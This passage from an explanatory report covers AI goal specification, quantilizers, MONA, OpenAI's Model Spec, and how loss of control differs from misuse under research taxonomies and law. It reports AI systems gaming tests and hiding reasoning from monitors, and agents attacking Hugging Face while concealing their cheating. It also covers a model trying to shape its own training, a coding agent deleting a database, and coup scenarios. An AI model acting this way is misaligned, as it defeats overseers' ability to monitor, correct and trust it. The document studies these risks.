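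Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more cautious than the evidence warranted reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that an agent dealing with a person of limited rationality will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain about what that person wants. The analysis assumes that the person and the agent both know the prior, which the paper calls unlikely in practice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that the agent can't always trust the person to be rational.

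A deeper difficulty is that the agent's uncertainty tends to disappear as it learns. In the game, the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. An agent that had watched people for years might be nearly certain of what they want. If its prior had ruled out what they actually want, it would be nearly certain of something false and would have little reason to wait.

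The support for this approach is mostly mathematical. Language models don't contain an explicit list of possible human goals with a probability for each, so it isn't obvious how developers would give a model the right prior. But the idea is useful without the mathematics, because an agent that asks before doing something doubtful gives people a chance to correct it.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

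Another option is to keep the flawed goal but stop the agent from searching for the plan that scores best. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, called a quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a base distribution, which consists of the plans a trusted source, such as a careful employee, might produce and how often each would come up. The quantilizer ranks these plans by how well they score on the flawed goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

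For example, suppose that one in every 1,000 plans the employee might produce would be catastrophic, and that this plan scores best. An agent that maximises the proxy will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten, so it has a one in ten chance of choosing it. In general, a quantilizer makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If only one plan in a billion is catastrophic, the risk with q = 0.01 is at most one in ten million.

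The limit applies to good plans too. If the employee would find a cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer will find it at most once in ten million. The guarantee also weakens if the agent chooses each step separately. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it would be if the employee were acting.

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from a starting policy (the model's behaviour before this stage of training). Training then maximises

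λ × expected proxy reward − KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL is the same measure of difference as in the theorem on how much information a safe goal needs. Here λ is the optimisation pressure, so a smaller λ means more restraint. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each plan by e^(λ × its proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

This is the formula from the railway example, with λ in place of the agent's power. There, the agent shared people's values except that it rated a crash best, and all four results were equally likely at the start. Keep the same values, but suppose that the starting policy is careful, with a crash rate of one in 1,000 and an equal chance of each of the other results:

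| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average true value | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% |

Moderate pressure makes the agent more useful despite its flawed goal, while strong pressure makes disaster almost certain. But the average doesn't show all of the danger, since the row with the highest true value has 21 times the original crash rate.

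Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their March paper and call it Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best an agent could do if it knew nothing about its environment or what people want. No matter how few bits of information the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit will improve on this starting point if the pressure is set correctly. The theorem requires only that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are sometimes better than others.

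A little pressure helps if the proxy and the true value are positively correlated across the plans that the starting policy would produce. Restraint doesn't make every poor proxy useful, however. In the original railway example, where a crash is as likely as any other result, the true value falls as soon as λ rises above zero. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of any improvement, which may be tiny if the proxy carries very little information.

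The penalty can also fail to prevent rare disasters. Raising the probability of a plan from one in a billion to 1 percent adds only about 0.15 to the penalty. If λ is 1, the agent benefits from doing this once the plan's proxy reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about 15. The penalty therefore doesn't solve the problem Kwa and colleagues studied, in which errors in the reward are occasionally enormous. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would not allow such a large increase, however high the reward.

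Marklund and colleagues describe both this penalty and stopping training early as ways to limit what an agent learns about its environment, but they acknowledge that this also limits how valuable the agent can be. People want very capable agents because such agents might find solutions that nobody else would, and the starting policy rarely produces those solutions. Competition also gives companies a reason to increase the optimization pressure, at least until the harm becomes visible.

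### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Developers can also reward an agent for what it does, regardless of the result. For example, the rule "never change a safety limit without approval" forbids the electricity company's agent from loosening a limit on its own, even to prevent power cuts. Training an agent to imitate people is another example, since the agent earns reward for doing what a person would have done. However, rules must cover the right actions, and imitation gives an agent little reason to do better than the people it copies.

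Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that tries to keep more of the benefits of planning. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. Under MONA, it earns credit only for

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgment, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be later. The overseer does the looking ahead, so the agent learns long plans only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

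Suppose the electricity company's agent weakens a test on Monday and submits faulty code that passes it on Friday. Ordinary training gives the Monday edit some of the credit for Friday's reward. Under MONA, the edit's reward depends only on the overseer's judgment of it on Monday. The overseer doesn't have to foresee the trick, as long as weakening the test doesn't look like a good idea in itself.

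The researchers compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid and correct tests, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code then did poorly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received less reward in training but wrote better code.

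In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more concern. The monitor didn't catch this, and the model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as it could have without that information, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

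The researchers once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality openly. The model with ordinary training still hid it. The researchers suspect that this model already tended to avoid the subject, which would mean that a model can hide its reasoning without pressure from a monitor.

In the third experiment, an agent moved around a grid, earning 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and losing 0.01 for each step. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera's view and then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single block, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval signal, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but it could often still do so without cheating over some range of planning horizons.

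The benefit depends on not basing approval on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its score as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy detected the signal. The researchers warn that even a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve a trick without understanding it.

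MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers, or stop an agent from making a bad action sound good to the overseer. It also requires that no single step can do unacceptable harm, which is hard to ensure for an agent that can run commands on live systems. The method only removes a reason to learn tricks that take many steps, so a model could still pursue goals it had picked up in some other way.

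Like quantilizers, agents trained with MONA lose some capability. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could monitor and correct. That advice looks weaker since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded break-ins nobody had noticed. But the experiments that support MONA are small. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, while OpenAI's agents took far more. On such long tasks, other AI models would have to do most of the approving, and they might miss the same tricks or share the agent's mistakes.

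### Written principles in current AI systems

Companies that sell AI agents don't use any of these designs in pure form. They write down how a model should behave, and people or other models judge its answers and actions in training. Much of this training rewards the model for doing what the judges think the user meant. It may also reward measurable results, such as passing tests.

OpenAI's Model Spec is one such document. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment where their instructions run out. This is meant to address the problem of incomplete instructions in Russell's cancer and airport examples.

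OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue whatever they think is best for the world. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, that chain consists of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, while benefiting humanity is the company's own goal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both following instructions only literally and deciding privately what someone "really" wants. If a model expects that a user might regret a request, it should raise the concern and let the user decide, much as an agent in the off-switch game can wait for a human's decision.

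According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of the Spec requires models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. An agent in the off-switch game would disable its switch if it expected the engineer to be wrong half the time, but a model that followed the Spec would leave the switch alone however poor it thought the engineer's judgment was. The rule governs conduct, so it doesn't depend on the model having the right prior.

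Other rules address failures seen in recent incidents. Models should not delegate actions that they are forbidden to take themselves. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule would cover Claude Mythos 5's argument that its real targets were simulated. But in AISI's replays, telling the model that the targets were real did not make it attack less often, so a written rule might not be enough either. OpenAI also moved the general instruction to control side effects to a level that users can override, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

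### Whether written principles solve the specification problem

Principles written in ordinary language improve on a short list of measurable rewards because a model can apply them to cases nobody listed and OpenAI can revise the text when it finds a mistake.

Written statements of values still require a proxy. During training, the model responds to judges' scores, not to the document. A judge who sees only the final result may reward a hidden break-in, even if the document calls for honesty. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach its models the values in its Model Spec, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and acknowledges that the models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

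The model also has to learn how much weight to give each principle. Faithfulness to a user's intent can conflict with avoiding harm to others, and a model that gives weight to both could still balance them terribly, like the agent in the restaurant kitchen. The Spec's chain of command settles some conflicts, but Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

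So the specification problem has largely moved from writing the goal to training a model that acts on it. The evidence that this training works is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task, but in OpenAI's later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such break-ins far rarer. Written guidance can therefore greatly change behaviour, though agents may not follow it under the pressure of a long or impossible task.

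A model may also affect what it learns. OpenAI reports that, during reinforcement learning, one of its internal models sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its outputs to be left out of training. Those choices may have been well meant, but a model with the wrong priorities could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing them. Its good behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence that it had learned the principles.

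## How loss of control is told apart from misuse

An agent that does exactly what its user intends will cause harm if the user intends harm. Specifying the agent's goal more accurately doesn't remove this danger, and could make the agent more useful to a criminal. Most researchers and lawmakers therefore treat misuse and loss of control as separate risks, and they usually tell them apart by whether a person intended the harm.

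That test settles the clearest cases, but an unintended harm is not always a loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, give the example of a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it without asking. Nobody intended the purchase, but it did little harm and the agent didn't resist anyone.

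### Four questions

Four questions distinguish loss of control from misuse more fully than intention alone does. The table applies them to a criminal who gets a model to write malware, and to an electricity company's agent that takes over the control room's accounts to prevent power cuts, locking the engineers out.

| Question | Criminal with malware | Agent that locks out the engineers |
|---|---|---|
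| Who intended the outcome? | The criminal | Nobody |
| Did the system follow its instructions? | It followed the criminal's and broke the developer's | It pursued its goal in a way that nobody had authorised |
| Could those responsible stop it? | Yes. The criminal could stop at any time, and the developer could close the account | Not before the damage was done |
| Which safeguard failed? | The model's refusals, or the developer's checks on its users | Training, monitoring, or the limits on the agent's access |

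Whether the system followed its instructions is a poor test by itself for telling loss of control from misuse. Russell's cancer machine does exactly what it was told, and so does a model that writes malware on request. The question still matters because a developer, a company that deploys the system and a user can all give it instructions, and they may want different things.

Loss of control differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as Operator's purchase, in that nobody can stop the system. This has to be judged by what people could do in practice. For example, OpenAI had the power to switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but it didn't realise in time that it needed to.

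Which safeguard failed matters most to the people who have to prevent a repeat. A model that was better at refusing harmful requests would have stopped the criminal, but it would have made no difference to the electricity company, because its staff never made a harmful request.

### Three ways of dividing up the risks

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to simply dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. In their terms, misuse is when people use AI unethically, and an accident is when an AI system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend. Both descriptions focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes people's incentives and circumstances, and how these shape the way people build and use AI.

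Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They say the car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. An investigator looking only for someone with bad intentions or a technical fault would miss the pressure on the engineers.

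Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four categories:

- Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment occurs when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Mistakes occur when a system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks come from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

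In DeepMind's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. If the agent had known and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's intentions, that would have been misalignment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they no longer exercise real control, even though no system has acted against them. A clinical study cited in the report gives one small sign of such reliance. After several months of working with AI support, clinicians were about 6 percent worse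 at finding tumours without it.

| Source | A person intends the harm | One system causes harm nobody intended | Harm comes from many separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Misalignment or mistake | Structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction, including active loss of control | Systemic risk, including much of passive loss of control |

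These schemes differ more than they appear to in the table. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use structure as a way of looking at causes, so the Uber crash can be an accident and also have a structural explanation. DeepMind treats structural risk as a separate category for harms that nobody could have prevented by changing one person or one system. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on systemic risks is about jobs and human autonomy.

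DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, which can be very hard to establish. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets that it believed were simulated. That sounds like a mistake, but telling it the targets were real did not reduce its attacks, which suggests misalignment. The distinction matters because better information would fix a mistake but not a misaligned goal.

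Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control can be intentional. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction but also discuss people who might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. They might do so out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to a particular system. By the usual test, at least the malicious cases would be misuse. Uuk and colleagues avoid the overlap by studying only active loss of control that no human intended. They also define control as the developer's ability to reliably predict or steer the system.

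*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses a different approach, taken from safety engineering. Engineers using it describe a plant or an aircraft as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits. The controllers have lost control once the process is outside those limits, even if every component worked as intended. Intention is then only one of several ways to describe how the loss happened. Another is speed, since people could lose control in a sudden takeover or over many years. This is a practical way to look for weak points, but a company still needs to ask about intention to know whether to look for a criminal or retrain its agent.

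### How serious a loss of control has to be

Published definitions also disagree about how much harm is necessary for an event to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition of their report, from 2025, required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very costly would count. The new definition includes them.

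The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) defines loss of control more broadly, as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not require the loss to be lasting. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still and includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope.

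Three cases show how much these definitions differ: Operator's purchase, the attack on Hugging Face, and a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux that Stix and colleagues describe. In the scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports operate very slowly until people take the systems offline, and recovery is slow because the AI resists removal.

| Definition | Operator's purchase | Hugging Face attack | Infrastructure lockout |
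|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, as Stix and colleagues read it | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Stix and colleagues base their narrower reading on the rest of the Code, which classifies loss of control as a systemic risk. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, and one unwanted purchase can't meet those conditions. Their reading is sensible, but under the Code developers should assess risks before they materialise, so a minor incident can still matter as evidence that a major one is possible.

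### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI to find out what researchers usually mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the others involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

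The researchers placed the 12 scenarios on a graph whose axes are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever process it has started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which is separate from standing the fallen ones up again.

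They used economic damage to measure both, and converted it into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale runs from 0 for $1 of damage to 100 for $550 trillion, which corresponds to extinction, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, which scores 71.

Stix and colleagues then defined three degrees:

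- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Operator's purchase is one example. Another is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people manage it in the end. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including the infrastructure lockout.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

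Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which set $1 billion as the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They don't count deviation as loss of control, because none of the 12 scenarios was that small.

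This reasoning is weak. People who write scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones, so the lack of small examples is better evidence of the writers' preferences than of what loss of control is. The same US assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have put the boundary much lower. An agent that nobody could stop for a month would count only as a deviation if it did $1 billion of damage. The researchers do say that their boundaries are inexact and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

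The graph also gives every scenario the same score for severity and persistence. The scenarios rarely included how long the harm would last, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. As a result, the graph can't represent a disaster that is over in an hour or a harmless program that nobody can ever remove, the cases that would show why persistence should have its own axis.

The degrees can't distinguish loss of control from misuse either, because they measure only the harm. A criminal's computer worm and a runaway agent that did the same damage would be rated the same degree. But the degrees can help a government decide how much to prepare for a risk once it knows which kind it faces.

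### Whether malice is worse than indifference

The two risks differ formally under Marklund and colleagues' definitions. An indifferent agent tends towards orthogonal value, while an agent directed to do as much harm as possible tends towards worst-case value, which is lower. The second agent is therefore more dangerous if both are equally capable and have the same access to the world.

Misuse is not necessarily the greater risk, because few people who misuse AI want the worst possible world. An extortionist needs victims who still have money and banks that still work. Suppose the world's value is 100 now, would be 0 if it were shaped by goals unrelated to human values, and would be −100 in the worst case. A gang whose malware does 1 unit of damage leaves the world at 99. An indifferent agent that took over most of the world's resources could leave it near 0, even though nobody intended harm.

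Which risk deserves more attention also depends on how likely each is. If one such gang strikes every year, misuse causes 1 unit of harm a year. If the yearly chance of a takeover is one in 1,000, its expected harm is 0.1 units a year, and if the chance is one in 50, its expected harm is 2 units. Forecasters' estimates of that chance differ by far more than these two do, so the formal contrast can't settle which risk deserves more attention.

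It is also hard to tell the cause of a harm from its size. An outcome far worse than a world optimized for goals unrelated to human values would point to malice, but every incident so far has been far less severe than that, and at this level a crime and a runaway agent can look the same from outside. For example, Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

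### Safeguards against each risk

Developers try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would use them for harm. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter the models' inputs and outputs. They can also close the accounts of people who break the rules and offer the most capable versions only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

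All these measures rely on the developer controlling users' access to the model. They largely stop working when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

Loss of control calls for different measures from misuse, because there may be no harmful request to refuse or malicious user to block. DeepMind proposes that developers first try to train a model to pursue the goals they intend, then use monitoring and limits on access in case the training has failed. Uuk and colleagues give a related reason for using both. A system that reliably pursues its developers' objectives will stay under their control, but developers may still be able to control one that doesn't if their other safeguards are good enough.

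Stix and colleagues would start with how people deploy a system, since researchers don't agree on which abilities make loss of control possible or how strong those abilities would have to be. They recommend examining three things, which are easy to illustrate with the electricity company's agent:

- The deployment context is the task and its surroundings. The company should ask whether an agent ought to be working on a live power grid at all, and whether a failure there would spread to hospitals or water supplies.
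- Affordances are the means the agent has of affecting the world. If it can do its job without internet access, it shouldn't have any.
- Permissions are what the agent may do with those means. It might be free to read the safety limits but need an engineer's approval to change them.

They warn that a more advanced system might manipulate users into giving it more access. They also expect some failures to continue even if researchers solve alignment, because systems can malfunction in other ways. They therefore recommend emergency plans that governments can carry out quickly.

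Monitoring and the ability to halt a system help against both risks. A developer can catch misuse by watching its customers, but to catch a loss of control it also has to watch its own systems, including those it hasn't released. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored its internal coding agents, but that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system that wasn't monitored by default. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, criticised the test environment. Such plants often physically disconnect their most important systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's models could reach a service for downloading software.

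### Definitions and duties in law

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must assess the risks those models pose and take steps to reduce them. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They have two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

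California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, the law has no definition of loss of control, but it does define catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which it does one of three things:

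- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Help with weapons is nearly always misuse, and evading control is loss of control. The rule on cyberattacks and other crimes covers both misuse and loss of control, because it depends on oversight rather than intention. It would apply to a criminal who starts a hacking agent and leaves it to run, and to an agent that begins hacking without anyone's instruction.

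Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are particularly relevant to loss of control because an agent can escape from its developer before any customer has used it.

All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

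- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

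Under these rules, the distinction between misuse and loss of control affects what a developer must report. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must file a report. If a criminal uses a model to help make a weapon that kills ten people, the most natural reading is that the developer need not report it, since ten deaths fall short of a catastrophe. This may seem backwards, as the criminal did more harm, but one defence of the rule is that police will investigate ten deaths anyway, while a loss of control inside a company may be invisible to outsiders.

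New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions, as the New York State Senate's text shows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the governor had threatened to veto the original bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise took much of its text from California's law but kept several of the original provisions. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the short reporting deadline among the main differences.

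| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First public summary of incidents due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

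### Reporting rules after the July incident

When OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, critics pointed out that the company may have had no legal duty to disclose the attack. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law think tank, told Booth that the state laws set such a high threshold for reporting that companies would report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the New York legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying had weakened it.

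Both laws cover slightly more than Booth describes. Besides the incidents Booth mentions, which risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, they cover a loss of control that injures one person and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack caused no known injuries, so deception is the only likely ground for a duty to report it. The agents looked for ways to hide their cheating, and the hacking test was not designed to bring out deception. But the agents were mostly hiding their cheating from automatic checks, and a lawyer would have to show that their deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

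The critics are right that a serious failure could escape these rules. An agent could break into dozens of companies without injuring anyone or doing a billion dollars of damage. But a lower threshold would not by itself have informed the public, because developers report to a state office and both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public gets only yearly summaries without names. Lower thresholds would mainly help officials notice a pattern of small failures before a large one.

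Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating the July attack and similar incidents at Anthropic, whose models gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

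On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

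The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers say this means the Act doesn't cover testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. Criminals usually can't use a model until its developer releases it or someone steals it, but an agent can do harm outside the company while its developer is still testing it.

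## Cases that fall between the two, and the case against the distinction

The answers to the four questions all indicate misuse for a criminal's malware, and loss of control for an agent that locks out engineers. They conflict when a person intends only part of the harm, or when nobody intends any of it but someone takes a risk. The table shows which category each answer supports in four such cases.

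| Case | Who intended the outcome? | Did the system follow its instructions? | Could those responsible stop it? | Which safeguard failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extortionist loses control of his hacking agent | Misuse, then loss of control | Misuse, then loss of control | Loss of control | Both kinds |
| A tester switches off a model's refusals and it attacks an outsider | Loss of control | Loss of control | Depends on how soon the tester notices | Mostly loss of control |
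| A small group seizes power with obedient AI | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, since the group could stop | Misuse |
| Institutions hand decisions to AI one at a time | Neither | Neither | Loss of control | Neither |

### A criminal and a tester who lose control

Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. The agent copies itself onto other machines so that nobody can interrupt the job. It goes on to attack other hospitals after the first one has paid and the extortionist wants to stop. The first attack is misuse, and the later ones are a loss of control.

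David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticised the usual division of risks in a 2023 blog post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). One commenter on the post would class a would-be dictator who can't control his AI as an accident, because his aims make no difference if he can't achieve them. That is a reasonable description of the outcome, but it is less useful for prevention, since a model that refused the extortionist's first order would also have prevented all the later attacks. Prevention also depends on where the model runs. If the extortionist rents it from a company, the company may still be able to close his account, but if he runs published weights on his own computers, perhaps nobody can stop the model.

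In the tester's case, a security firm switches off an agent's refusals so that it can look for weaknesses in the firm's own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network. Nobody meant the supplier any harm and the agent went beyond its instructions, so this is mainly a loss of control. But the firm chose to accept a higher risk, and the refusals it switched off, a safeguard against misuse, might have prevented the break-in.

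### A small group that seizes power

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarising a longer report, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which each generation would build into the next.
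- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Coup plotters might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new system and gradually use it to gather power.

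This looks like plain misuse, because the AI does what the group wants. The case is harder to classify if the AI is secretly loyal to the executive, because the army that bought it then has a system with a hidden goal that its officers can't correct. Whether anyone has lost control depends on whom you count as responsible for the system.

The plotters could also lose control of the AI themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup leader can't easily use people to supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned system could then keep the power it had seized, perhaps with the leader as a temporary figurehead. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies a definition from political science under which AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them isn't enough to make an event a coup. Even under this definition, an AI system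 could end up in charge after a coup.

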